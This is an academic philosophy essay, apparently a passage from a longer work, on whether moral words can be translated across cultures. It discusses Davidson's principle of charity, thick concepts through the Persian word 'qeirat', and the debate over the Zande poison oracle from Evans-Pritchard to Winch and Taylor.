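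But perhaps they also say "tavo" of a tightly woven basket, a neat theft and an enemy raid that took all their cows. Someone says that what his brother did was tavo and that his brother should be ashamed of it, and he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself. A different translation is now more charitable, and the word probably means something like "thorough". If so, the onlookers were commenting on how the man did the flogging, and she doesn't yet know what they think of flogging children.

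Alternatively, tavo may mean "good", and the onlookers may dislike hurting children as much as she does but believe that the boy has a fatal illness that only pain can drive out. In that case, they disagree with her about medicine. She could check this by asking what they would think of a man who flogged a healthy boy.

Suppose, finally, that they called betrayal and cruelty tavo and never applied the word to kindness. Cooper's reasoning would count against translating it as "good", whereas Hare would ask whether they were commending these things. It is hard to imagine how people could raise children while sincerely teaching them to betray one another, so I would expect her to find a mistake in her notes.

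Her choice also depends on what charity is supposed to maximise. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, criticises Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street for arguing from moral disagreement to relativism with a principle that makes as many of people's beliefs true as possible. Such a principle could lead to relativism because the linguist can make both the onlookers' beliefs and her own true by taking "tavo" to mean "good by our standards", so that their beliefs don't contradict hers. Dogramaci also rejects Robert Williams's argument that there is real moral disagreement, which instead uses a principle that makes people as rational as possible. The linguist would find the relativist translation hard to maintain if the onlookers, on learning what she thought, told her she was wrong and tried to change her mind.

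### Davidson's interpreter and Gadamer's

Davidson's principle of charity looks a lot like Gadamer's fore-conception of completeness. Midtgarden (2026), in *Ramberg's hermeneutical reading of Davidson and Rorty*, describes how Bjørn Ramberg has developed the comparison. Ramberg reads both Davidson and Gadamer as giving considerations of truth a certain priority over considerations of meaning.

Davidson and Gadamer differ over when the agreement needed for understanding has to exist. According to Lazurca's *Modelling Speech and Speakers* (2022), Davidson requires only that speaker and hearer end up understanding the speaker's words in the same way. They need not have shared a language beforehand, and may never use the words that way again. Gadamer thinks that conversation depends on an agreement already present in a community's language and shared practices. He therefore treats speakers as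 members of a group, while Davidson treats them as individuals.

Lazurca argues that Gadamer's interpreter can recognise more cultural difference than Davidson's can. He imagines a sentence that two interpretations fit equally well. Under one, the speaker agrees with the interpreter, and under the other, which is correct, he disagrees with her. Asking other members of the community doesn't settle the matter. Lazurca thinks that Davidson's interpreter then has to choose the interpretation that produces agreement, and so misunderstands the speaker. Gadamer's interpreter treats the conflict as a sign that her own view is only one possibility. She chooses the interpretation on which the community disagrees with her, because members of a group are more likely to agree with each other than to agree both with each other and with an outsider.

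I don't think this last step works. The members of the community agree with one another on both interpretations, so their usual agreement gives no reason to prefer either. An interpreter who always chose difference in doubtful cases would misinterpret the onlookers at the flogging when they only meant "thorough". Davidson's interpreter is also less constrained than Lazurca suggests, since she can consider people's upbringing when judging whether they are likely to hold a belief she finds false. But Lazurca is right about the value of evidence from the wider community. The linguist could interpret "tavo" only after hearing it used of baskets and goats, and she might never have learned enough from one onlooker.

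### Learning a language without translating it

Davidson closely connects understanding people with translating them. Yet children learn their first language without another to translate it into. If the linguist stayed for ten years, she might learn to use tavo perfectly and still know no English equivalent. She would have excellent evidence that these people speak a language, because she would speak it too. MacIntyre later made the possibility of understanding a language without being able to translate it central to his account of rival moral traditions.

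Scholars can also recognise a language before they can read it. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but scholars are confident that it is writing, partly because many of the tablets look like accounts. Davidson could answer that they have merely not translated it yet. He could also say that if the linguist has learned what tavo means, she can explain it in English, adding a word if she needs one. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that any moral language an English speaker can learn may be translatable into some future, larger English. The linguist still has to write her report in the English that her readers know now.

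Michael Forster, a historian of German philosophy, adapted Davidson's title for his reply, "On the Very Idea of Denying the Existence of Radically Different Conceptual Schemes" (1998). Forster defends the view, which he traces to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, that people in different periods and cultures have had deeply different concepts. He thinks this is a question for historical and anthropological evidence, which an argument about the conditions of interpretation cannot overrule. Davidson's remark about Whorf suggests he might respond that scholars who report such differences do so in their own languages. But Whorf could explain a Hopi idea in English even if English speakers didn't already have it, as Razavi and his colleagues did with qeirat.

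Carol Rovane makes the more radical claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there may be separate moral "worlds" whose judgments neither agree with nor contradict one another, though nobody could embrace both. She accepts that people in different worlds might then be unable to learn from or teach each other about morality. Davidson's argument seems to me stronger here, because an observer who could learn nothing of a community's morality would have trouble saying why she thought it was a morality.

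Charles Taylor takes a position between Davidson's and Forster's in "Understanding the Other" (2002) and in a chapter of Dostal's *The Cambridge Companion to Gadamer* (2001). According to a review of the *Companion* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Taylor sees a basic similarity between charity and Gadamer's fusion of horizons. He agrees that no human outlook is so alien that outsiders could never understand it. But he thinks Davidson goes too far in rejecting the idea of conceptual schemes altogether, because people then lose a way to acknowledge outlooks deeply unlike their own.

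Taylor's worry makes sense given his view of how people come to understand one another, which he contrasts with coming to know an object such as a rock. Someone studying a rock wants a final account that will rule out further surprises, and the rock has no view of her that she must take into account. In a conversation as Gadamer describes it, either person may have to change their aims, and the result depends on who they are. Taylor says that a history of the fall of Rome written in twenty-fifth-century China cannot be the same as one written in eighteenth-century England.

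The linguist, for instance, wanted to learn whether tavo meant "good" or something else. She might discover that its speakers don't distinguish moral faults from bad manners or poor health, and that they use one word to praise a boy for being moral, polite and healthy. Her original question would then have no straightforward answer. If she found the same pattern in their words for shame, duty and illness, she could reasonably call this "a different scheme". Someone looking for as much agreement as possible might have translated each word with the closest English one and missed the pattern.

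Davidson leaves room for such discoveries, at least on a small scale. He says that one language may have simple terms with no matching expression in another, and that we can be clear about failures of translation when they are "local enough". He also thinks that nothing can force us to decide whether a difference lies in people's concepts or in their beliefs. So Taylor is partly complaining about where charity leads interpreters to look.

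The idea of a wholly untranslatable moral language is harder to defend. Davidson thinks it makes no sense. Someone who believes there could be languages nobody would ever recognise may accept only the weaker claim that there can be no evidence of one, but that still means no anthropologist could justifiably report finding one.

By contrast, people on both sides can examine a local gap. English and Persian speakers agree about what a car crash is, that the woman in the passenger seat is the driver's wife, and that the man shouting at them means to insult. This agreement lets them say where English words misdescribe what the passenger feels, even if they need many pages to fill the gap.

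## Why moral words resist one-for-one replacement

Calling a man a coward means saying that he gave way to fear and criticising him for it. "Qeirat" seems to combine description and evaluation in a similar way. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called such concepts thick. His examples include "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing but convey little about what it is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams seems to have taken the label from "thick description", a phrase of Gilbert Ryle's that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz adapted.

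Williams described thick concepts as both action-guiding and world-guided. Someone who sees that an act would be cowardly often has a reason not to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it. The facts also limit what people can call cowardly. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity, a charge the accuser has to take back if the other person turns out not to have broken any relevant agreement.

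The obvious way to translate a thick word is to describe neutrally what it applies to, then add that its users approve or disapprove. R. M. Hare thought that thick words have these two parts. This account works for some terms of abuse. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, give the example of "Kraut", which means "German" and adds contempt. Anyone who can tell who is German can predict whom a bigot will call a Kraut, without knowing what the bigot has against Germans.

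### McDowell's argument

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that words for virtues don't work like this. He was attacking non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs that could be true or false. He imagined an outsider trying to learn a virtue word from a fairly close-knit community.

1. If the word means a neutral description plus an attitude, the description alone settles which acts the word covers.
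2. An outsider who had learned the description could then predict how members would use the word in new cases, "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration".
3. No outsider could do this with a word like "courageous".
4. So the word does not consist of a neutral description plus an attitude.

McDowell thought the outsider had to try to understand the community's admiration, but didn't have to share it. The third step depends on what philosophers call shapelessness, the idea that the acts a virtue word covers have no common pattern that someone could see without understanding why people admire them.

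Hilary Putnam's example of cruelty, which Elstein and Hurka discuss, makes it more plausible that moral words resist one-for-one replacement. Defining "cruel" as "causes deep suffering", plus condemnation, gets some cases wrong. Surgeons caused terrible suffering before anaesthetics, but they were not normally being cruel. And someone who debauches a young person to stop her from fulfilling a great talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. A lexicographer could revise the definition to exempt surgeons and include wasted talents, but she would decide what to change by asking herself what was cruel.

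If McDowell is right, an outsider who memorised when Persian speakers say "qeirat", without understanding why they care about it, would eventually misapply the word. A description of a value could then pass the test of new cases only if it also explained why people care about that value.

### A two-part definition of qeirat

The earlier description of qeirat, as a readiness to act when someone threatens, insults or betrays what one feels bound to protect, looks like a two-part definition if we add "and Iranians admire this". But "insults" and "betrays" are thick words themselves, so McDowell's outsider can't have them. A neutral version might read:

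A person feels qeirat, a strong emotion with an urge to step in, when someone hurts, laughs at or touches a member of his family or speaks against his country or religion, or when his partner has romantic contact with another person. Iranians approve of people who feel it.

Suppose a dentist hurts a man's daughter while pulling her tooth, and the man is furious and wants to stop him. This fits the definition of qeirat, but Iranians probably wouldn't praise the father's qeirat, because the dentist has done nothing wrong. Or suppose an old friend teases a man's wife at dinner and she laughs, and the next day a stranger shouts the same words at her in the street. The definition covers both remarks, though only the stranger's is an insult. It leaves out a guest who pointedly ignores his host's mother, because he hasn't hurt, laughed at or touched her. These cases are invented, and Iranian speakers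 would have to confirm how they would describe them.

Someone could revise the definition to exempt dentists and old friends and to include rude guests, but they would need to know what counts as wronging a person's family to know what else to change. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of research on qeirat lists intrusions against "culturally agreed-upon" norms for romantic and family relationships among the triggers. An outsider can't recognise such an intrusion without knowing which approaches people in that culture consider improper.

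The second half of the definition, "Iranians approve", is also wrong. Razavi and colleagues found mixed judgments, which depended partly on whether a man or a woman showed qeirat.

However, most of the problem cases disappear if we put "insults" and "betrays" back into the definition, since English speakers know that dentists aren't insulting anybody. So McDowell's argument shows at most that nobody can explain qeirat in English without using evaluative words. Readers may still apply these words by English standards and get some new cases wrong, for example because they disagree with Iranians about when a look becomes a leer.

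### Definitions with gaps for evaluation

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can work out what an interesting thick word covers without making evaluations. They think McDowell's argument refutes only the simplest kind of definition, in which the description alone determines what the word covers, and they propose two other kinds.

In the first, the description limits which cases could qualify but doesn't settle which ones do. They suggest that to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has some properties, *as a distribution*, that would make any distribution good. The definition doesn't name these properties, so one person may think that equal shares are just, and another that people should get what they deserve, while both use the same concept and disagree about how to apply it. But someone who calls helping a stranger distributively just has misused the term.

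The second puts another evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they were defending Greek civilisation, but a man who refuses a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. To tell courage from foolhardiness, we have to know what is worth dying for. Elstein and Hurka treat Putnam's examples the same way. They replace "pain" in the definition of cruelty with "evil" and add that the agent wants the evil or is indifferent to it.

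On this pattern, qeirat might be defined as a reaction that is good because someone is moved to act by another person's wrong against somebody or something he has a duty to protect. This definition excludes the dentist and includes the rude guest, if ignoring a man's mother wrongs her. Its evaluative words are all thin ones, which English has. But a reader can't apply it until she learns what Iranians regard as a wrong and whom they think a person has a duty to protect. She needs to know these views even if she thinks they are mistaken, because Elstein and Hurka distinguish the cases a community *takes* a word to cover from those it really covers. A translation of this kind would therefore need a long commentary as well as the short definition.

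Allan Gibbard had earlier given a similar account of "lewd". He thought that to call an act lewd is roughly to say that it goes beyond certain limits on sexual display and so warrants a special feeling of shock and censure. The word's descriptive meaning doesn't fix the limits. Unlike Elstein and Hurka, Gibbard thought that different thick words involve different feelings, so on his view a translator must also identify the feeling. That could be difficult for qeirat. In the 19 interviews Razavi and his colleagues conducted, the three types of situation had distinct emotional, physiological and cognitive profiles. A translator who followed Gibbard would have to explain why Persian speakers treat all three as one feeling.

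Jonathan Dancy objected to Gibbard that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part of "lewd" could be a neutral concept on its own. Elstein and Hurka reply that it could, but it would be a different concept that applies to different cases. For example, the descriptive part of "distributively just" applies to every distribution, including unjust ones. This seems a good answer to Dancy.

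A harder objection concerns which judgments come first. Iranians may not start with a list of wrongs and work out from it when qeirat is appropriate. They may decide whether a remark wronged a man's wife partly by asking whether a person with qeirat would let it pass. If so, an outsider who needs to know what counts as a wrong before she can understand qeirat is going in a circle. Elstein and Hurka allow that people sometimes reason from a virtue to what is good or wrong, but they insist that the goodness of a goal explains why pursuing it shows courage or integrity, and never the reverse. They find it deeply implausible that someone could know a goal was good in the way that matters for courage but need a separate judgment about whether it was good in the way that matters for integrity.

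Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that those who think thick concepts can't be broken down are also committed to some strong claims, namely shapelessness and, through it, radical holism and particularism. Roughly, they must hold that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count against another, and that no general principles determine when.

### Whether the approval belongs to the word

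Simon Blackburn wants to separate attitude from description partly so that people can criticise the attitude. His example is calling adult women "cute". He thinks the men who do this admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and that nobody could say what was wrong with this if the appearance and the admiration were inseparable. An Iranian might want to say that men do react this way when a sister has a boyfriend, and that nobody should admire them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that inseparability needn't prevent such criticism. Even if a thick word has no complete neutral equivalent, people can agree that "cute" has something to do with looking childlike, and then deny that looking childlike is admirable in a grown woman.

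Blackburn also observes that the attitude can change with the occasion. "Frugal" is usually praise, but not when said of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. This suggests that a translator should describe qeirat and separately report who admires it, in whom and when, which would fit Razavi and colleagues' findings better than a general statement of approval. But Elstein and Hurka count Blackburn among the philosophers who gave the simple kind of definition that McDowell's argument does refute, and a translator who followed him would still need a description that could account for the case of the dentist.

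Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), goes further and argues that the overall approval or disapproval thick words convey comes from how people use them and is not part of their meaning. As a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, a word like "lewd" may come to be used only by people who disapprove of sexual explicitness. Once everybody knows this, they assume that anyone who says "lewd" disapproves.

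His evidence includes people who dislike the word "chaste" because they see nothing good in sexual restraint. They avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" and asking "Is Isolde chaste?" If the praise were part of what people assert with the word, they could deny it or ask about it without committing themselves to it. Their reluctance suggests that the praise is a background assumption, which people seem to accept just by using the word. Matti Eklund gives another example, in which someone complains that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes it will be lewd next year.

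But it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel and add that it was not bad in any way. Philosophers had relied on their own intuitions about such sentences, but Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested whether ordinary speakers hear them as contradictions, according to the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. Väyrynen's encyclopedia entry reports that people did find it odd to cancel the evaluation so directly, but that the experiments did not cover less direct cases like the carnival. Brent Kyle offers another explanation of why some people avoid "chaste". People who think sexual restraint is never good may conclude that *nobody* is chaste, and even asking whether Isolde is chaste would imply that she might be.

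If Väyrynen is right, an English expression could mean the same as "qeirat" without conveying admiration, and a translator could explain the admiration in a note. But he thinks neutral paraphrases of thick words are rarely available, perhaps because what counts as rude or generous varies with the context. He also allows that these words' meanings may contain embedded evaluations, like the greater goods in Elstein and Hurka's definition of courage. Researchers could test whether his view holds for "qeirat" by asking Iranians who reject the value whether they are willing to say that a man *lacks* it.

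### The sympathetic observer

Williams agreed with McDowell that an outsider can't learn a thick concept while standing "quite outside the evaluative interests" of the people who use it. But he thought imagination could be enough for an outsider to understand the concept without sharing the value. His sympathetic observer sees the point of the concept, can anticipate how people will apply it, and can even join in their discussions of its use, much as an anthropologist can follow talk of witchcraft without believing in witches.

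If the observer says in his own voice that a man has no qeirat, he seems to be reproaching the man by a standard he doesn't hold himself. He can avoid this by saying that the man lacks "what they call qeirat". Williams considers the objection that if a headman calls a boy F, where F is one of the local thick concepts, and the observer thinks the headman spoke truly, then the observer should be willing to call the boy F too.

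Williams replies with a comparison to school slang. In his example, pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and only members of the school may use the name. An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can report that Smith said so and that what Smith said was true. Williams admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the outsider can refer to the building in another way, while the observer has no independent term for exactly the things that are F. Still, Williams thinks that both lack only the membership needed to use the word, and that this doesn't stop them from recognising that a statement using it is true.

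A researcher writing about another community can report that the passenger in the car crash showed qeirat, as Iranians understand it, and her report can be true or false even if she thinks his wife should have answered for herself. If Väyrynen is right, the researcher may have more freedom than Williams allows, since she could use the word in her own voice and explain that she means no praise.

Williams also doesn't ask her to suspend judgment. People who don't practise human sacrifice may be horrified by people who do, and the two groups will think of the killing in different terms. Those who are horrified need not have misunderstood anything, because they are reacting to the deliberate killing of a captive.

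### How reflection can destroy ethical knowledge

Williams considers whether people who use thick concepts have ethical knowledge by imagining a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and never reflect on them. They believe the judgments they make with these concepts, and would withdraw a judgment if they learned that the facts were different. Williams thinks these judgments can be knowledge if we regard them as part of a way of life. If we instead regard them as attempts to discover the truth about values, they also imply answers to general questions the members have never considered, such as whether theirs is a good way to live. In that case, the members probably don't have knowledge, because they would probably use the concepts differently if they considered those questions.

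Williams prefers the first view, and it leads him to conclude that "reflection can destroy knowledge". Once the members ask whether they should live this way, they have to use thin, general concepts, and they may no longer be able to use some of the old thick ones. If so, they can't form beliefs with those concepts any more, though their earlier beliefs don't become false and Williams does not deny that they were knowledge. They now see their old judgments as the sympathetic observer did, as knowledge they do not share.

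The disagreement among the Tehran students shows that Iran is not a hypertraditional society, and Williams says many real traditional societies criticise their own practices. But something similar could happen to one person. A woman who grew up praising qeirat may come to think that no man should answer for his wife. She still knows how people use the word, but she can't sincerely reproach anyone for lacking qeirat.

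The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that people in her position lose the concept. She might keep it and use it as a criticism, or set it aside because it no longer fits how she sees the world. She might also keep using it as praise, but for different things. The students who said that qeirat had nothing to do with gender may have been doing this, although a single survey can't show whether their view is new.

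Williams thought that discouraging questions to protect traditional knowledge would lead to disaster. He denied that ethical knowledge is necessarily the best ethical state, and thought people might gain understanding as they lost that knowledge. He also noted that ethical reflection becomes part of the practice it examines and changes it. An interviewer who asks a man whether qeirat is a good thing may therefore be asking him to step back from the concept she wants him to describe.

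## Whose language the description should use

A researcher who writes in English that a man lacks "what they call *qeirat*" has borrowed one Persian word, but she still has to decide which concepts to explain it with. She could keep to the concepts of the people she is describing, look for neutral terms, or work out a new vocabulary by comparing the two communities. Philosophers have argued about this choice largely through one example, the poison oracle of the Azande, who live along the Nile-Congo divide. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them and described the oracle in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937).

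### The poison oracle

Suppose a Zande man suspects that a prince called Ndoruma has put harmful medicine in the roof of the man's hut. An operator gives a substance called *benge* to a chicken while the man asks whether Ndoruma is responsible. They have agreed beforehand that the chicken's death will mean yes, and it dies. The operator then gives benge to a second chicken, and the man asks whether the oracle spoke the truth. This time survival means yes, and the chicken lives. Azande consult the oracle before any important step.

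The English name "poison oracle" is already a doubtful description. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande have no concept like "poison" and don't treat benge, the substance used in the oracle, as a poison. They gather and prepare it under strict taboos, and if a man approaches the oracle the day after having sex with his wife, they expect it not to reveal the truth.

Many of the questions people ask the oracle are about witchcraft, which the Azande regard as a power to harm others that some people inherit along with a substance in their bodies. Evans-Pritchard's chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events* describes what this idea adds to their ordinary knowledge of causes. In one example, a granary collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande know that termites had eaten the supports and that the people were there to escape the heat, but they also want to know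 why it fell just when those people were underneath. English speakers call this a coincidence, while the Azande attribute it to witchcraft, which they call the "second spear". When they hunt, the first and second men to spear an animal share the meat, and both count as having killed it.

The belief also carries moral expectations. Evans-Pritchard found that a Zande who suffers a misfortune is usually angry rather than awestruck, because he thinks that someone has harmed him out of spite. But he can't use witchcraft to excuse his own lying, theft or adultery. Evans-Pritchard heard only one man try this, after telling a lie, and everybody present laughed. The Azande also say that witchcraft follows ill-will, so, according to *Witchcraft*, someone who wants to avoid suspicion must not show ill-will towards his neighbours. Describing witchcraft as a mistaken theory of accidents would leave all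 of this out.

Zande witchcraft belief does look like a mistaken theory in places. When the oracle gets something wrong, the Azande may say that the benge was bad or that witchcraft interfered. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's observation that such explanations for the failure of a rite are available in advance. Witchcraft is also supposed to be inherited, and members of a Zande clan are related through the male line, so if one man is a witch, his whole clan should be witches. Relatives can have a dead suspect's intestines examined for the witchcraft substance. A few positive results spread across the clans would therefore prove that everybody was a witch, and a few negative ones would prove that nobody was. The Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept the conclusion. Evans-Pritchard thought they had no theoretical interest in the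 subject and were never in a situation that forced the question on them.

He was certain that the Azande were wrong, and opened his chapter by saying that witches, as the Azande conceive them, "clearly cannot exist". He called their beliefs "mystical notions", and *Witchcraft and selfcraft* points out that his definition of the term already assumes such beliefs are false, since mystical notions attribute qualities to things "which they do not possess".

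### Winch's case for Zande standards

The British philosopher Peter Winch attacked this verdict in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). He admired Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork and agreed with him that the Azande were no less intelligent than Europeans. An Englishman who says that rain has physical causes has usually learned this from the people around him, just as a Zande learned about rain magic, and has not investigated it himself.

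Winch objected to Evans-Pritchard's further claim that scientific ideas agree with objective reality and magical ones do not. The comparison requires a conception of reality that belongs to neither science nor magic, but Winch thought Evans-Pritchard was using the scientific one. Scientists can check a hypothesis by experiment, but only people who already know what counts as an experiment and a result can do so.

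Winch insisted that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent, though his view can sound as if believing something makes it true. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes him on this and on the extreme relativism that he thought would follow from giving it up. Winch denied only that science is the one way to do this checking. In the Book of Job, for example, God's reality does not depend on what Job thinks, but Job could not have settled the matter with an experiment. Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, defends Winch by looking at how people use the word "real". A real banknote contrasts with a forgery and a real leg with an artificial one, and people check each in a different way. The oracle similarly lets the Azande distinguish those who are really bewitched from those who only seem to be.

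Winch discussed the contradiction about inheritance using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. People enjoy a board game until someone notices a simple trick that lets the first player always win. They can still move the pieces, but they can no longer try to win, so the game is over. The Azande, by contrast, carried on as before when they heard the argument about clans. Winch took this as a sign that they had never been building a theory of the world, and that the European who presses them towards a contradiction has misunderstood what they are doing.

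Their indifference is weak evidence for this. Evans-Pritchard also remarked that accepting the conclusion would have put the whole notion of witchcraft in doubt, and people often decline to follow an argument that would undermine so much of what they believe, even when they do have a theory.

Winch suggested that the rites the Azande perform for their crops, rather than stating a theory, express an attitude to the fact that crops can fail however well people tend them. He compared the rites to Christian prayers that end "if it be Thy will", which he thought help believers accept not getting what they ask for. He saw in Zande ideas about witchcraft a drama of resentment, revenge and atonement that lets neighbours go on living together after a misfortune.

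Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, accepts Winch's argument about reality but thinks the details of the oracle count against this reading. If the Azande were not asking for information, they would have no reason to explain away wrong answers and no need for the second chicken. Mounce compares the second chicken to checking whether a witness is reliable, which makes sense only if there is something to find out, such as whether Ndoruma went near the roof. For contrast, he describes a scene from Tolstoy in which Caucasian tribesmen, surrounded by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament and tie themselves together with leather thongs. They don't expect this to save them or tell them anything.

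Winch could reply that the Azande use the oracle mainly to decide what to do. A man warned against a journey stays at home, so nobody learns whether it would have gone badly. This is true, but someone who relies on advice usually wants it to be correct. Mounce seems to be right about the oracle, though his argument doesn't show that the crop rites are also attempts to find something out.

In *Overcoming Incommensurability Through Intercultural Dialogue*, Healy (2013) recounts how the debate then split between universalists and relativists. Universalists such as Steven Lukes and Alasdair MacIntyre defended logical and scientific reasoning as a standard for every culture. Healy objects that people who think of rationality differently are bound to do badly by that standard. But he also rejects the relativist view that cultures share no standards, because people who can't compare cultures have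 no good grounds for respecting one either.

Winch never proposed describing the Azande only in Zande terms, and it is doubtful whether anyone could. Evans-Pritchard found it useless to ask a Zande what his people thought about witchcraft, because the question was too general. He worked out their principles from dozens of cases in which people said things like "a tree fell on so-and-so" and "he has been bewitched". No Zande would have told him that witchcraft explains coincidences. Anyone who writes down a Zande *doctrine* of witchcraft therefore adds to what the Azande say.

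Winch thought that English speakers should extend their own categories to make room for Zande magic. To guide them, he proposed three "limiting notions", birth, death and sexual relations, which matter in every known society, whatever institutions people build around them. An outsider baffled by a practice can ask how it relates to these. MacIntyre had said he could make no sense of reports that some Aboriginal Australians carried their souls about in a stick or a stone and anointed themselves as if dead when they lost it. Winch compared this to a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair and asks her forgiveness if he loses it.

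This helps an outsider find a starting point, as do the shared circumstances that Hayashi lists, but it may not take her much further. *Winch and Wittgenstein* (2008) objects that nobody can understand what a people find significant in life without understanding their concept of agreement with reality. An outsider can easily tell that Azande who consult the oracle after a man's funeral are concerned about death. But they are asking who killed him, and she can't understand that question without knowing what they think a killing is.

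### A vocabulary that belongs to neither side

One way to avoid choosing between Zande and English concepts is to describe only what any observer could record. In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), Taylor criticised political scientists who wanted to do this by building their subject on "brute data", facts that nobody could challenge by offering another interpretation. They could record that a man raised his hand at the right moment in a meeting, and treat his values as further facts about him, such as which sentences he agreed with on a questionnaire. They could then compare societies in what Taylor calls a universal vocabulary of behaviour.

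Following this plan, an observer of the oracle would report that one man gave a substance to two chickens while another man talked, and that one chicken died. She might add that both men agreed with the sentence "Witches cause illness", but she still would not have said that they consulted an oracle.

Taylor argues that some practices depend on the distinctions people draw in carrying them out. Counting marks on slips of paper is voting only if the people involved distinguish a valid vote from an invalid one and a free choice from a forced one. Taylor compares these distinctions to the rules of chess, without which people could push pieces of wood around a board but could not play chess.

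Taylor's main example is negotiation. When English speakers talk of entering negotiations, breaking them off or bargaining in good faith, they assume separate parties who are free to deal with each other or not. Taylor contrasts this with reports of the traditional Japanese village, where people put a high value on unanimous decisions, and where two organised sides each pressing for the best terms would have destroyed the agreement that village life rested on. He says the villagers did not have the same practice under another name, so their lack of a vocabulary for negotiation was unlike a lack of Newton's vocabulary for the planets, which move in the same way whatever people call them.

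The same seems to be true of the oracle. Giving benge to a chicken counts as a consultation only because the Azande distinguish good benge from bad, and an operator who has kept the taboos from one who hasn't. An observer who leaves out these distinctions has described a different event, so she needs Zande concepts to describe the consultation.

The Polish-born linguist Anna Wierzbicka looks for neutrality in meanings instead. In *Understanding Cultures through Their Key Words* (1997) and other books, she defines culturally important words using a small vocabulary that she believes has equivalents in every language. The list has grown to about 65 items, including "someone", "want", "know", "good", "bad" and "because". She thinks scholars who explain foreign words with English ones such as "dependence" bring in English attitudes without noticing.

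"Dependence" is a common translation of the Japanese word *amae*, which the psychiatrist Takeo Doi made famous as a key to Japanese social life. Wierzbicka's definition, slightly simplified, says that a person X who feels amae towards Y thinks something like this:

- When Y thinks about me, Y feels something good.
- Y wants to do good things for me, and can do them.
- When I am with Y, nothing bad can happen to me.
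- I don't have to do anything because of this.
- I want to be with Y.

X feels something good because of these thoughts. The definition avoids the weakness that the English word "dependence" suggests. If Wierzbicka is right about her list, Japanese speakers can also read the definition in Japanese, with no loss of meaning, and say whether it is correct. They can't do this with a definition that uses "dependence" or "indulgence".

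Linguists dispute whether the list is universal. Daniel Everett argued in 2005 that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for "all" or for any number, though "all", "one" and "two" are on the list. Defenders of the list answer that he misanalysed the Pirahã words. In the Australian language Yankunytjatjara, one verb, *kulini*, covers both thinking and hearing, which are separate items on the list. Wierzbicka's collaborator Cliff Goddard says the verb has two meanings, and that its grammar shows which one a speaker intends. Goddard may be right, but if linguists can always divide an awkward word into two meanings, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the list. So the defence depends on how good the grammatical evidence is in each case.

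Critics also question whether the definitions are specific enough. A hospital patient could have all of these thoughts about a favourite nurse, and an outsider couldn't tell from the definition whether a Japanese speaker would call this amae.

Wierzbicka's method can also be tried on the oracle example. A rough definition of being bewitched, made up here for illustration, might read: "Something bad happened to this man. It happened because someone felt something bad towards him. This someone has something inside their body. Because of this, they can do bad things to people without touching them." An English reader can follow this easily, and it includes the ill will that the description "a mistaken theory of accidents" leaves out.

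The word "because" is a problem for Wierzbicka's list of simple words. MacIntyre had assumed that a neutral idea of one thing affecting another applied equally to Zande magic and Western science. Winch replied that even English speakers mean different things when they ask what made John get married and what made an aeroplane crash, so the Azande may well mean something else again. Wierzbicka could answer that "because" covers all of these meanings without specifying which one applies. But the difference matters to the Azande, who call the termites the first spear and witchcraft the second. A longer description could no doubt express this difference in simple words, but its writer would first have to understand what the Azande meant, and the list of words can't provide that understanding.

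### Taylor's language of perspicuous contrast

Taylor proposed another answer in "Understanding and Ethnocentricity", a lecture he gave in Delhi in 1981. Rothfork quotes the main passages in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Papers 2*. Taylor thinks an account of what people do has to make them more understandable as people with purposes of their own, and that predicting their behaviour is not enough. The interpreter has to master their description of themselves, but she doesn't have to use it in her explanation. Her explanation should normally make their actions clearer than they were to the people themselves.

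Taylor rejects two ways of choosing the language. The first follows from what he calls the incorrigibility thesis, that outsiders may never correct a people's understanding of themselves. Someone who holds this may say that a tribe dances during a drought to recover its sense of what matters in life, not to bring rain, so there is no claim about the weather to correct. Winch's reading of the crop rites comes close to this. The second is to describe everyone in the interpreter's own terms and treat any difference as a mistake. Taylor's example is the anthropologist James Frazer, who regarded magic as a kind of failed technology. In Taylor's view, this approach allows scholars from a dominant culture to "correct" everyone else.

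He thinks both positions wrongly assume that the language must be either theirs or ours. He proposes a "language of perspicuous contrast", in which the interpreter can present both ways of life "as alternative possibilities in relation to some human constants at work in both".

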